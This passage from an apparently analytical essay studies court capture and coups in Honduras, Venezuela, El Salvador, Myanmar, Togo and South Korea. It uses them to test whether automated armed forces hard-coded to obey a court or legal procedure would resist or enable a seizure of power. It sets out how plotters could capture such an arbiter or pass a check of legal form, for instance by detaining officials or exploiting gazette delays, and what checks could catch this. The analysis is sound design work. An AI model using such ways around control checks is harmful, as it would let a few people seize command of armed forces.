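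On 10 December Congress appointed a commission to investigate the judges' "administrative conduct". The commission reported before dawn on 12 December. Congress approved the report before dawn too, with soldiers and police surrounding the building, then dismissed the four judges who had voted against the police law and named their replacements. Nobody had told the judges about the proceedings or asked for their side, and they were following events on television.

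They went to the Supreme Court to ask its president to call an emergency session. When they heard of an order to send soldiers to the Court and to their homes, they left and took refuge at the home of one of them, who had private guards.

Congress dismissed the judges using the same power to "disapprove" conduct that it had used against Zelaya. The judges protested that they had no administrative duties for Congress to disapprove of, because Congress had taken those duties away in 2011. They also appealed, but such appeals go to the Constitutional Chamber, where the new members and the one judge who had kept his seat stepped aside. The Court's president eventually formed a panel that included himself, which rejected the appeal on the ground that members of Congress were not public officials. He had signed a protest against the dismissals the day after they happened, but a president of Congress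 said in 2014 that the Court's president had also helped to arrange the names of the replacements.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on 29 November 2023, almost 11 years after the dismissals. According to its press release, *Honduras Is Internationally Responsible for the Arbitrary Removal of Four Justices* (2024), the court found that Congress had no authority to remove the judges, had misused its powers to punish them for their decisions, and had followed no established procedure. It ordered compensation and changes to the law. The judges' terms had ended in January 2016, so the ruling came too late to protect the chamber.

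Congress passed an impeachment law in April 2013, four months after it dismissed the judges without one. In *Situacion de la independencia judicial en Honduras* (2025), the Due Process of Law Foundation, a legal advocacy group, still calls impeachment an "ambiguous" way to remove senior judges.

### How much the dismissals prove

Congress dismissed the judges after the ruling on the police law, and Honduras later told the Inter-American Court that the model cities ruling had been another reason. Neither ruling concerned military command, so the dismissals don't show that plotters attack a court because the army obeys it. Politicians may have learned from the events of 2009 that the Honduran court was worth controlling, though Venezuela is a better test of that argument. Nothing in the judgment's account of 2012 suggests that Congress was thinking about the army.

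The events in Honduras do show how quickly a majority in Congress could replace judges whose court the army had obeyed. The process took two days from the appointment of the commission, and the last steps took one night. Congress didn't have to enlarge the Court, as Venezuela's legislature did in 2004. The constitution required the votes of two-thirds of all members of Congress to elect a judge, but a majority of those present was enough to remove four. The strict rules on appointment gave little protection because there was no proper rule on removal.

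Congress also needed to replace only a few judges. Under the constitution, a unanimous decision by the chamber's five judges is final and counts as a decision of the whole Court. If they disagree, the case goes to the full Court, without the judges who have already heard it. After 12 December the chamber consisted of four new appointees and the judge who had voted to uphold the police law. As long as those five agreed, the other ten judges had no say. A week before the dismissals, 12 of the Court's judges had publicly defended the chamber, so winning over the full Court would probably have been much harder.

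Under the same rule, the four judges could not have voted on the police law when it came before the full Court, which was due to decide on 12 December. Dismissing them could not directly change that vote, but it could change the outcome of later cases and frighten the judges who were about to vote.

Designers who hard-code obedience to a court therefore have to consider the smallest group that can issue rulings in its name. If the forces accept a ruling from a five-member chamber, the size of the full court does not protect against capture.

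A majority of Congress carried out this capture with the president's support. A colonel with sixty soldiers, or even a loyal battalion, could not have done it by the same route. An arbiter like the Honduran Court would protect better against a military coup than against a self-coup by a president whose party controls the legislature.

It is less clear what automated forces would have done that night. Nobody disputed that Lobo was commander-in-chief, so the forces would presumably have gone wherever he or his generals sent them, including to the streets around Congress. But if the four judges had got their emergency session, the full Court could have declared the dismissals void and ordered the forces to protect its members. Hard-coded forces would have obeyed that order, while human soldiers might well have sided with the president and Congress. Hard-coding would have given the Court a way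 to defend itself if enough judges could meet before the other side stopped them.

Congress could have replied that the four were no longer judges. The forces would then need a list of the Court's members, which would ultimately come from Congress because Congress elects the judges. The outcome would depend largely on when the forces updated the list. Congress notified the Court of the changes on the morning of 12 December, but the official gazette did not publish its decree until 29 December. Forces that relied on the gazette would have recognised the old judges for another 17 days, long enough for the Court to meet and the opposition to organise. The same delay would keep a corrupt judge in place for 17 days after a lawful removal.

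### The refilled chamber lifts the re-election ban

On 22 April 2015 the Constitutional Chamber declared that the ban on presidential re-election no longer applied. It also set aside the part of the constitution that made the ban impossible to amend. Congress had appointed the four replacements to serve until January 2016. The fifth judge was also new, because the judge who had sided with the government over the police law had become attorney general in 2013.

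The ruling helped Juan Orlando Hernández, by then president of Honduras, who had led the Congress that dismissed the judges (The Tico Times, *Inter-American Court Condemns Honduras for Judicial Purge*, 2024). He ran for re-election in November 2017, the electoral authorities declared him the winner after a disputed count, and he remained in office until January 2022. Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, succeeded him, and her government admitted that the dismissals had been illegal.

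The quarrel over the police law is enough to explain why the judges were removed in 2012. Hernández, who led Congress, was not yet president, and the timing doesn't prove that he removed them so that he could be re-elected in 2017. But the removals could benefit him later even without such a plan, because the judges Congress chose for the chamber could decide questions that nobody had been thinking about when it appointed them.

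Automated forces bound to obey the Court would have accepted Hernández as their commander for a second term. The Honduran army accepted him too, so hard-coding obedience to the Court would have changed little.

Forces bound to the text of the constitution might have behaved very differently. The article that banned re-election also said that anyone who broke the ban, proposed changing it or supported those who did must leave office immediately. Read literally, it could have required the judges to leave office as soon as they ruled in 2015. It could also have required Zelaya to leave in March 2009, when he called for the consultation, because he had said publicly that re-election would be on the new assembly's agenda. Machines that enforced their own reading of the article could have removed an elected president without a warrant, three months before soldiers did.

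## Venezuela, 2004–2026: packing the supreme court and using it against the legislature

Venezuela's National Assembly got a friendly supreme court by adding seats, rather than by replacing judges one for one as the Honduran Congress did. The movement led by Hugo Chávez, and later by Nicolás Maduro, then controlled the court for about two decades. The court, called the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, works in chambers, and its Constitutional Chamber has the final say on what the constitution means. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces seized Maduro, five judges of that chamber decided who would act as president and so command the army.

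### Twelve new seats

Officers overthrew Chávez in April 2002, but other soldiers restored him within two days. That August the Tribunal, which then had 20 judges, voted 11 to 8 against putting four senior officers on trial for the coup.

In May 2004 the Assembly, where Chávez's supporters had a narrow majority, passed a new law on the Tribunal. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon 2020) dates the government's complete control of the court from this law. The law raised the number of judges from 20 to 32 and made it much easier for the Assembly to dismiss them, either by impeachment or by annulling their appointments. Electing a judge still took two-thirds of the Assembly at first, which Chávez's supporters did not have, but after three failed votes a simple majority was enough.

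A majority of 32 is 17, so a government that filled all 12 new seats needed support from only five of the 20 existing judges, eight of whom had voted to try the officers. The Assembly also annulled the appointment of the Tribunal's vice-president, Franklin Arrieche, who had written the 2002 ruling, and filled the new seats that December. A study cited by Landau and Dixon found that the Tribunal never ruled against the national government between 2005 and 2014.

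The government may have packed the Tribunal partly because of its influence over the army. The judges had protected officers who took part in a coup, which gave Chávez a military reason to want different judges. But their ruling was about punishment, and soldiers did not rely on the Tribunal to decide who commanded them. Chávez dealt with the army separately, by promoting officers loyal to him. He had to win over both the army and the court because his soldiers were human, whereas controlling the court would have been enough if the forces had been hard-coded to obey it.

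Chávez still needed more than two years after the 2002 coup to pack the court, and he did it in full public view. As in Honduras, it also required an elected majority, which the officers behind the coup did not have.

### The Assembly loses its powers

Maduro became president after Chávez died in 2013. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the Assembly's 167 seats, exactly the number it needed for a two-thirds majority. With that majority it could amend the constitution and rewrite the laws that organise institutions such as the Tribunal.

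After a number of judges resigned or retired together, the outgoing Assembly, with a few weeks left, named 12 new ones in an emergency session, by Landau and Dixon's count. Judges who joined in December 2004 would otherwise have served their twelve-year terms until December 2016, when the opposition would have had a say in choosing their successors.

The refilled Tribunal then worked through the new Assembly's powers:

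1. Its Electoral Chamber upheld fraud complaints against three deputies from a remote area, which put the two-thirds majority in doubt.
2. The Assembly swore the three in anyway, so the Tribunal held the whole Assembly in contempt and ruled that any law it passed would be unconstitutional while the contempt lasted.
3. In late 2016 the Tribunal let Maduro issue the national budget himself. The judges reasoned that the country had to have a budget and that an Assembly in contempt could not pass one.
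4. In March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber extended this reasoning to everything the Assembly did. It announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself or choose another body to do so.

Even the attorney general, until then a Maduro loyalist, denounced the last step, and the United States put sanctions on the judges. The chamber soon withdrew the transfer of powers but left the finding of contempt in place, so the Assembly still could not legislate.

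Landau and Dixon call this abusive judicial review, which they define as constitutional interpretation by judges that intentionally attacks the minimum core of electoral democracy. In its weak form, judges uphold what the government has already done, as the Tribunal mostly did under Chávez. In its strong form, judges dismantle that core themselves, as the Tribunal did after 2015. Governments want judges to do this because people tend to presume that a court's decision is lawful, and foreign governments are slower to punish a ruling than a decree. Judges can also borrow respectable doctrines. The Venezuelan judges replaced a legislature that they had disabled themselves by citing "legislative omission", an idea that courts elsewhere in Latin America use to push a legislature that has neglected a duty.

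According to Landau and Dixon, the method loses force once everyone can see that the judges are not independent, which they think had happened in Venezuela by 2017. But hard-coded forces would treat a ruling from a discredited court exactly like one from a respected court, unless their designers had found some way to measure judicial independence.

### The army and two presidents

Throughout 2016 and 2017 Maduro was still the recognised commander-in-chief, and the armed forces stood by him. The National Guard broke up the protests that followed the March 2017 ruling. There were some small mutinies, but no large unit changed sides.

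In January 2019 the Assembly declared Maduro's new term illegitimate, and its president, Juan Guaidó, claimed the country's presidency. More than 50 governments recognised him. The Tribunal ruled the Assembly's acts void, and the army again stayed with Maduro.

Forces hard-coded to obey the Tribunal would have done the same. If they had been hard-coded to obey the Assembly instead, they would have changed commanders that month, so whoever had picked the arbiter years earlier would in effect have picked the president. But Maduro would then have had a strong reason to capture the Assembly as thoroughly as he had captured the Tribunal, so the Assembly would not clearly have been the better choice.

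This doesn't show that Venezuelan soldiers followed the judges. Officers ran food imports and state companies, intelligence agents watched the barracks, and the generals would probably have backed Maduro without any ruling. When Guaidó appealed to soldiers to join him on 30 April 2019, only a few dozen did. Such an appeal would have been pointless if the armed forces had been automated and hard-coded to defer to the court. That would have done little harm in Venezuela, where soldiers had already failed to act as a check on the government. It would do more harm in a country where the government had captured the court but not yet the army.

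### Who commands after Maduro?

The Tribunal had settled one dispute over the presidency in Maduro's favour before US forces seized him. In August 2024 its Electoral Chamber certified his re-election, although Hernández (2026) writes in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro* that the results show Maduro's opponent, Edmundo González, won by a substantial margin.

Under Venezuela's constitution, the vice-president replaces a temporarily absent president for 90 days, and the Assembly can extend this by another 90. If the absence is permanent, the vice-president serves only until an election, which the authorities must call within 30 days. The election requirement applies only in the first four years of a president's term, and Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) points out that Maduro was still in those years.

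The Constitutional Chamber applied neither rule. Acting on its own initiative, it found that Maduro's "forced absence" was a situation the constitution did not literally foresee, and it declined to decide whether the absence was temporary or permanent (Tribunal Supremo de Justicia, 2026). It ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to assume all presidential powers in an acting capacity, and ordered immediate notice to the military high command. It set no end date, and Janetsky and Debre (2026) reported speculation that she might use this omission to stay beyond the 180 days. Hernández considers the decision illegal and finds a precedent in January 2013, when the same chamber let Maduro stand in for the dying Chávez without declaring a vacancy.

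The next day the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, endorsed the ruling on television and the armed forces recognised Rodríguez, according to Citizen Digital's *Venezuela military recognizes Maduro's VP as acting president* (2026). That report gives the appointment a 90-day limit, which does not appear in the judges' text. On 28 January she formally took command, and Padrino declared that the entire armed forces swore loyalty to her (MIA's *Rodríguez takes command of Venezuela's armed forces*, 2026).

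The ruling may have made little difference to the generals, since Rodríguez was next in line under either constitutional rule and President Trump had indicated that Washington could work with her. Still, even a captured arbiter can prevent a fight over who is in charge by giving a quick and clear answer in a crisis, as an arbiter is supposed to. This court did so after the president vanished overnight in a foreign attack, and the army did not split.

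The Tribunal can also keep someone in charge by staying silent. The 180 days ran out in early July 2026. *Pérez Vivas y otros juristas exigen al TSJ pronunciarse sobre vacante presidencial* (Prado, 2026) reports that on 9 November a group of lawyers, including the former state governor César Pérez Vivas, went to the Tribunal to demand that it rule on whether the presidency was vacant. Forces hard-coded to defer to the Tribunal would still have been obeying Rodríguez. A built-in expiry date would at least have made the judges extend her appointment publicly, and would also have mattered in Madagascar.

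### El Salvador: one evening in May 2021

Chávez's supporters needed about seven months to pass their law and fill the new seats, whereas El Salvador's legislature replaced its constitutional judges in one evening. On 1 May 2021, the first day of the new session, 64 of its 84 members voted to dismiss all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, along with the attorney general. President Nayib Bukele's party alone had won a two-thirds majority. The judges ruled the same night that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but the legislature swore in replacements anyway, and police escorted the new judges into the court.

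That September the new judges ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, and Bukele won a second one in 2024.

In February 2020 Bukele entered the legislature with armed soldiers to press it to approve a loan, and the next day the judges of the old chamber ordered him not to use the armed forces in that way. They also clashed with him over pandemic measures, so we can't tell how much the order contributed to their removal.

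Hard-coding the armed forces' obedience to the court might have changed the result in El Salvador. The judges ruled before their replacements took over the building, and forces bound to obey them could have kept the replacements out. But the legislature had voted first and could have replied, as the Honduran Congress could have in 2012, that the five were no longer judges. The designers would have needed to decide in advance whether a court can rule on its own dismissal. Allowing this would make a corrupt court impossible to remove, while forbidding it would let a legislature with enough votes take control of the army in an evening.

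### Does relying on courts invite attacks on them?

Gardbaum (2018), in *What role for constitutional courts in protecting democracy?*, warns that if a constitution's designers treat courts as the last hope of democracy, courts may become its last hope sooner than they otherwise would. Designers who count on judges may neglect other independent institutions, and judges who decide election disputes make enemies of the winners. Landau and Dixon cite his related argument that new democracies might do better with weaker courts, because politicians would have less reason to retaliate against them. Landau and Dixon themselves worry that a very strong court is dangerous when someone captures it. That worry applies to a court whose rulings an army obeys automatically, since few courts have ever had as much power.

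The comparative evidence fits Gardbaum's warning but doesn't prove it. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) finds that governments in many countries have tried to weaken courts after rulings they disliked. Hungary's government, for example, changed the membership and powers of the Constitutional Court, which had struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed from 1990 onwards. This happens in established democracies too. In 2016 the legislatures of Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their state's highest court, which critics saw as attempts to shift the court's ideological balance. All of these are courts that governments attacked, so they don't show how many courts ruled against a government and were left alone.

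Governments also seem to target courts when they have few other ways to get what they want. Landau and Dixon cite research by the political scientist Maria Popova, who found that courts in 1990s Eastern Europe were less independent when political competition was stronger, apparently because insecure leaders needed the judges more. They explain Poland similarly. The Law and Justice party, which took office in 2015, lacked the votes to amend the constitution, so it put great effort into capturing the Constitutional Tribunal.

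This is better evidence that plotters would change their target than the histories of Madagascar or Honduras. If leaders turn to a court when other routes are closed, an army that obeys only the court would give them more reason to do so, because it would close one of the most important routes. The comparison is inexact because Poland's government wanted favourable rulings and wasn't plotting a coup.

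Gardbaum also gives the main reply to his own warning, that courts may be the hardest institutions to strip of their independence. In Public Seminar, Ginsburg and Huq give two examples of courts that stayed independent. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term, although he had appointed some of its judges, and he left office. South Africa's Constitutional Court repeatedly ruled against President Jacob Zuma before his fall in 2018. But Ginsburg and Huq also note that courts mostly react to events, so they can be attacked before they have a chance to rule.

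Poland illustrates both points. *The assault on postcommunist courts* (Bugarič and Ginsburg 2016) describes a law of December 2015 that raised the Constitutional Tribunal's quorum from nine judges to thirteen when only twelve were sitting. The judges struck down the law anyway in March 2016, but the government ignored the ruling and refused to print it in the official gazette. The judges were still independent, but their independence had little effect. Automated forces that relied on the gazette would never have learned of the ruling, and forces that enforced the new quorum would have rejected it.

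Versteeg sees a court's basic weakness as its reliance on attackers to comply when it declares their attack on it unlawful. Hard-coding the army to enforce the court's rulings would remove much of that weakness. An independent court would then be harder to subdue, but politicians would have a much greater reason to try. My guess is that the added protection would outweigh the added incentive unless one party can already change the court's membership lawfully.

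### Rules that slow packing down

Landau and Dixon doubt that any rule can stop a movement that stays in power long enough, but a good rule can delay it, and the movement may lose an election in the meantime.

One such rule is to stagger the judges' terms. Suppose a court has nine seats and one falls vacant each year. A movement that starts with no allies on the court and wins every election needs five years to get a majority. If it can add ten seats by ordinary law, it can get one with a single vote of the legislature. Staggering therefore helps little unless the constitution also fixes the number of seats. Venezuela's did not, and neither do those of Arizona, Georgia or the United States as a whole. The constitution also has to protect judges from dismissal. El Salvador's judges had staggered terms and were still dismissed together.

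Judges can also defeat staggered terms by retiring early while their allies still control appointments, as happened in Venezuela in 2015. A ban on filling seats between an election and the new legislature's first sitting would have blocked that manoeuvre.

Requiring a supermajority to appoint judges protects a court only while no party has a supermajority. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with a bare majority of the votes. It then amended the constitution and enlarged the constitutional court to 15 judges. Where no party has a supermajority, a minority can cause deadlock by blocking appointments until the court loses its quorum. Venezuela's 2004 law avoided deadlock by letting a simple majority appoint judges when two-thirds could not agree, which made the two-thirds rule ineffective. Passing the choice to a different body after repeated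 failed votes would be safer.

Dividing court appointments among several bodies works best if some of them are not political. In Colombia, the president, the highest administrative court and the supreme court each draw up the lists of candidates for three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats, and the Senate chooses from them. Even a president with a loyal Senate can therefore fill only three seats from his own lists. Venezuela also involves several bodies in appointments, including a nominations committee and the watchdog offices called the Citizen Power, but this gave little protection once the same movement controlled them all.

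All these rules also make it slower to repair a captured court, which is why Landau and Dixon accept that adding judges can sometimes help democracy. Venezuela may soon test this. In August 2026 the Assembly gave initial approval to a reform meant to give civil society a larger part in the nominations committee. The reform came out of talks between the government and the opposition, according to CiudadCCS's *AN aprueba reformar la Ley Orgánica del Tribunal Supremo de Justicia*. In October, Europa Press' *El Parlamento venezolano conforma el comité* (2026) reported that the new committee has 11 legislators and 10 representatives of civil society. One of its members expects it to deliver a shortlist of candidates around 17 December (La Verdad's *Comité prevé entregar lista de preseleccionados al TSJ* (2026)).

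Jorge Rodríguez, the acting president's brother, still leads the Assembly that will choose from the list, so the new judges may be no more independent than the old ones. But if they are more independent, automated forces designed to ignore new appointees for several years, as a precaution against packing, would keep obeying the court that Maduro's allies had chosen.

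## Myanmar, 2021: a lawful-looking decision made by detaining those entitled to decide

In Honduras and Venezuela, politicians needed legislative votes to capture a court. Myanmar's army lacked such votes because its allies had just lost an election badly, so it captured the constitution's emergency procedure instead. On 1 February 2021 it detained the president, put an allied vice-president in his place and, citing the emergency clauses, had him sign over all state power to the army's commander-in-chief.

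### The emergency clauses

The army itself drafted the constitution, which dates from 2008. Under section 417, in Constitute Project's *Myanmar 2008 (rev. 2015)*, the president may declare a nationwide emergency for one year. There must be a threat to the country's unity or sovereignty from attempts to seize power by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means". The president must also first "co-ordinate" with the National Defence and Security Council, which has eleven members:

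- The military controls six: the commander-in-chief, his deputy, one of the two vice-presidents, and the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, whom the commander-in-chief nominates.
- The other five are the president, the second vice-president, the speakers of the two houses of parliament and the foreign minister.

The military has a vice-president because three groups of legislators each elect one candidate, and one group consists of serving officers and soldiers picked by the commander-in-chief. The whole parliament then elects one of the three candidates president, and the other two become vice-presidents.

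The military could therefore outvote the civilians on the council six to five. But the council could not declare an emergency, so this majority was useless as long as the president refused to sign.

Once the president declares the emergency, section 418 requires him to transfer legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief, and parliament stops work. The president must then report the transfer to parliament, calling an emergency session if it isn't sitting.

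If the presidency falls vacant through "resignation, death, permanent disability or any other cause", the vice-president who won more votes in the presidential election acts as president until parliament elects a new one. In 2021 that vice-president was Myint Swe, a former general and the military's nominee.

### 1 February, step by step

The National League for Democracy, the party of President Win Myint and Aung San Suu Kyi, won 79.5% of the elected seats in November 2020 (Noel, *Unconstitutionality of the 2021 Military Coup in Myanmar*). The army alleged fraud. On 11 January 2021, 203 of the 664 legislators, most of them military appointees, asked for a special session on the allegations, but the speaker refused. The election commission rejected the allegations on 28 January, and the new parliament was due to open on 1 February.

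The army had a reasonable complaint about the speaker's refusal. Under section 84 the speaker "shall convene" a special session if a quarter of legislators ask for one, and just over 30% had asked. Noel considers the refusal lawful, as does the legal scholar Melissa Crouch in JURIST's *The Constitutional Fiction of Myanmar’s Coup* (2021). They argue that neighbouring clauses leave the decision to the speaker and president, and that election disputes belong to the election commission. Section 84 makes this the weakest part of their case, but refusing to call a session is clearly neither insurgency nor violence.

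In the early hours of 1 February, two senior officers entered Win Myint's room and asked him to resign on grounds of ill health. He told them he was in good health. They warned that refusing would cause him trouble, and he answered that he would rather die than agree. He gave this account at a closed trial, and his lawyer passed it on to reporters that October, according to The Diplomat (2021). If he had signed, the army would have had a resignation letter with a genuine signature, and outsiders would have found the rest of the procedure much harder to dispute.

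Osada writes that before dawn the military detained more than 100 people, including Win Myint, Aung San Suu Kyi and government ministers. It also sealed off parliament and confined the newly elected members to their guesthouses.

The military claimed that the presidency was vacant and that Myint Swe was acting president. Noel replies that a vacancy from "any other cause" cannot reasonably include detaining a president without legal grounds, since the constitution sets out a procedure for impeaching him. The authorities did not charge President Win Myint until 3 February, two days after he supposedly left office, and then only with breaking campaign and Covid-19 rules. Crouch adds that the military could not have won the two-thirds vote it needed to impeach him.

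Only military members and nominees attended the council meeting. Choudhry and Welikala argue in Verfassungsblog (2021) that the emergency was unconstitutional because the other members were absent. Noel supports this argument with section 412, which covers regional emergencies. If the full council cannot meet, section 412 lets the president consult four members, all from the military's side, and seek the council's approval afterwards. Section 417 has no such exception, so Noel infers that the graver decision it covers requires every member.

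It isn't clear whether Myint Swe became acting president before the meeting. Noel and Osada both write that he convened it in that role, but according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/483* (2021), which put sanctions on him, the meeting declared him acting president. If so, Myanmar's council met without anyone entitled to lead it.

Myint Swe declared the emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. An army-owned television station read out a statement citing sections 417 and 418 (The National, *Full statement from Myanmar military on state of emergency*). The statement treated the failure to act on the alleged fraud as a "wrongful forcible" attempt to take sovereignty. Harding (2021), in *Constitutional implications of Myanmar’s Coup on 1 February 2021*, observes that those words describe exactly what the army itself had done.

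Myint Swe never reported the transfer to parliament. The old parliament's term had ended the day before, and the new parliament's term could begin only with its first sitting, which soldiers had prevented. Noel thinks the army probably chose the date because it fell in this gap.

### What a check of form would have found

A decision is valid in form if the right office-holders took the right steps and signed the right documents. It is free if everyone entitled to take part could attend and could have said no. Automated forces can check signatures and offices fairly easily, but those checks show only that the form is valid.

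| Requirement | What a check of form would have found | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| A vacant presidency | The president was not at work, and the vice-president next in line had taken over | The army had detained the president after he refused to resign |
| Consultation with the council | A meeting of members who held their seats lawfully | The army had detained some of the absent members |
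| A declaration by the president | An order from the acting president | He was acting president only because of the detention |
| A report to parliament | No parliament in existence that day | Soldiers had stopped the new one from opening |

Every signature the procedure required was there, so a machine that checked the signatures against its list of office-holders might have accepted the order. Some people accepted it too. *Myanmar's coup was legal and therein lies Aung San Suu Kyi's problem*, a column in The National, endorses the analyst Maung Zarni's view that the army's constitution legalises coups in advance. Section 218 bars anyone from questioning an order made in the president's name on the ground that the president did not make it, so a machine that followed it literally might not have checked whether Win Myint agreed.

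A stricter procedural check might have rejected the order. If the automated forces had required all eleven members to attend, the army's six members would not have been enough. But under that rule, any member could block a genuine emergency declaration by staying at home, and an enemy could block one by killing a single minister. A quorum of seven would have required at least one civilian, but plotters could still have brought one to the meeting under guard.

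Myanmar's soldiers followed their commander, so the coup is little evidence of whether human soldiers would have refused. Automation could have made the coup harder to begin, since forces that obeyed the president would have defended him against arrest. But if a few people had got past them and held him for a morning, Myint Swe's signature would have brought the whole army over to the plotters. Such a plot could need fewer people than the sixty soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, and it would not depend on how the rest of the army reacted. Myanmar therefore supports the claim that hard-coding makes coups easier when the forces check only that a decision has the correct legal form.

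The army also produced this paperwork even though it could have seized power by force without it. Harding contrasts this with Thailand, where by his count the military has staged 12 coups since 1932 and overthrown the constitution each time.

A check on dates would have detected the junta's breach later. As Harding reads the constitution, an emergency can last at most two years with extensions, so this one should have ended by February 2023. The council lifted it only on 31 July 2025 (CNI News, *Nationwide state of emergency lifted*, 2025), and Min Aung Hlaing took office as president on 10 April 2026 (Xinhua, *Profile*, 2026). Neighbouring governments have begun to deal with him again while the war continues (Dominican Republic Post, *Myanmar’s coup leader-turned-president wins back neighbours despite war*, 2026).

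### Togo, 2005: a closed border

Togo's rulers kept the lawful successor out without arresting him. President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died on 5 February 2005, while the speaker of parliament, Fambaré Natchaba, was in Europe. Under the constitution, Natchaba should have become head of state and governed for two months while the country organised an election (Idrissou-Toure, 2005, *Tensions Rise Over the "Unconstitutional Charade"*).

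The prime minister announced that the land borders, the airspace and the airport in the capital were closed, according to The Spokesman-Review. Natchaba was already on his way home and had to go to neighbouring Benin instead. The army named Eyadéma's son, Faure Gnassingbé, president and argued that waiting for Natchaba would have risked instability (Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Togo lawmakers endorse late president's son as leader*). The next day parliament dismissed Natchaba as speaker and changed the constitution so that Gnassingbé could serve out his father's term, until 2008 (University of Texas at Austin's *Togo MPs pave way for new leader*).

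A machine that checked legal form would have rejected Gnassingbé on Saturday but might have accepted him on Monday. Designers could prevent this by having the forces follow the succession rules that applied when the president died, and ignore later changes until a new president had lawfully taken office.

They would also have to let a successor take command from abroad. If the forces had recognised Natchaba as soon as Eyadéma died, he could have ordered them by telephone to reopen the airport. If they had required him to take an oath in the capital first, closing the airport would have stopped him.

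### What else a checker would need to know

To tell whether a decision was made freely, the forces would need facts that aren't in the signed documents, and someone to vouch for each fact.

- **Why the office is vacant.** A doctor can certify a death, and parliament's records can prove an impeachment. A president who resigns should confirm it in person to a judge, with no armed people in the room. For permanent disability, Myanmar's constitution provides for a medical board if the patient is a judge, but section 73 names nobody to decide if the patient is the president.
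- **Whether absent members knew of the meeting and were free to attend.** The members themselves are the best witnesses, followed by their families, staff and lawyers. The forces should give no weight to the word of whoever is guarding them.
- **Whether members could reach the building.** Airlines, journalists and border officials in neighbouring countries would have known that Togo was closed. Automated forces might also have their own records of which units had surrounded a parliament, as troops did in Myanmar and as South Korean soldiers did in 2024 when they were sent to stop a vote.
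- **What happened in what order.** The council's secretariat could record when each person took office and when the meeting began, and send the record to parliament and the courts at once.

The people who know most about the coercion may be unable to speak. Win Myint's account took eight months to come out, so forces that waited for proof of coercion would have obeyed Min Aung Hlaing all that time. It would be safer to require each absent member to confirm that they are staying away by choice, and to treat silence as a sign that they aren't free. Members who wanted to boycott a meeting would then have to announce it. A member could still block a decision by disappearing, so the council would need a way to replace anyone who stayed missing, and plotters could capture that procedure too.

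Even witnesses who are free may not want to help. The Associated Press reached Natchaba by phone at his hotel in Benin the day after Eyadéma died, and he declined to be interviewed.

Judges, the obvious choice to vouch for these facts, may also be within the plotters' reach. Myanmar has a Constitutional Tribunal of nine members, whose rulings are final. The junta appointed new judges to it on 8 February, one week after the coup, and Noel cites reports that Min Aung Hlaing had forced the old ones to resign. Witnesses in several cities, or abroad, would be harder to detain in one night, but few governments would let a foreign embassy help decide who commands their army.

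Designers could also give each office-holder a second code that looks like the normal one but signals coercion, as some burglar alarms do. This would protect against a president being forced to sign, but it would not have helped in Myanmar, where the president refused to sign and his replacement appears to have signed willingly.

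## South Korea, 2024–2026: soldiers sent to stop a parliamentary vote

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers had kept Myanmar's new parliament from opening, but those sent to stop South Korea's sitting National Assembly from voting failed. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members who had got past police and special forces voted to end martial law. The constitution required Yoon to comply. The Assembly could therefore already end one use of military power, which is much of what an arbiter for automated forces would do.

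### A majority of all 300 members

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, if he needs military force to deal with it. He must notify the National Assembly without delay, and he must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demand it.

The Assembly has 300 seats, and the demand needs 151 votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Yoon's People Power Party held 108 seats and other members held 192. If everyone voted with their party, Yoon could keep martial law in force by preventing 42 of those 192 from entering the chamber.

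Article 77 sets no deadline for the president to comply. It also doesn't forbid him to declare martial law again the next day.

### The night of 3 December

Yoon accused the opposition of paralysing the state with impeachments and budget cuts, and suspected fraud in past elections. Shortly before his broadcast, he briefly explained his plan to the prime minister and nine other Cabinet members. The Constitutional Court later ruled that this was not the deliberation the law requires. It also found that he had not obtained the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers, according to The Korea Herald's translation of the verdict, *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*.

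| Korean time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:28 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 22:30 | Soldiers from military intelligence enter the National Election Commission |
| About 22:50 | Police close the gates of the Assembly |
| About 23:05 | Police start letting in members and staff who show identification |
| About 23:25 | The martial law command publishes a ban on political activity, including the Assembly's |
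| About 23:35 | Police close the gates to everyone again, including members |
| About 23:50 | The first helicopters land special forces in the Assembly's grounds |
| About 00:35 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| About 00:50 | The speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the session |
| About 01:00 | 190 members vote to end martial law, with none against |
| About 04:30 | The Cabinet approves the end of martial law |

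About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. Yoon called the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade. Some members, including Woo, climbed over the wall, but others never got in.

The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, that there did not yet seem to be enough members in the chamber to pass the motion. Yoon ordered Kwak's men to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there".

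Yoon gave a similar order to Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul. The Seoul Central District Court convicted Lee, Kwak and three other commanders in September 2026, and *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026) reports its findings. Yoon told Lee to go into the chamber and carry the members out one at a time, and Lee passed the order down. The day before the decree, Lee had written a memo on sealing off the Assembly with counter-terrorism troops. Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, had a memo providing for the arrest of 14 people. The defence minister told Yeo to locate 14 people, including the speaker and the party leaders.

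Of the cases so far, this is the clearest evidence that a plotter will target an arbiter because of its legal power over the army. Honduran and Venezuelan politicians had several reasons to want friendlier judges, but Yoon sent soldiers into the chamber because a vote there would oblige him to withdraw them.

### Officers who stalled

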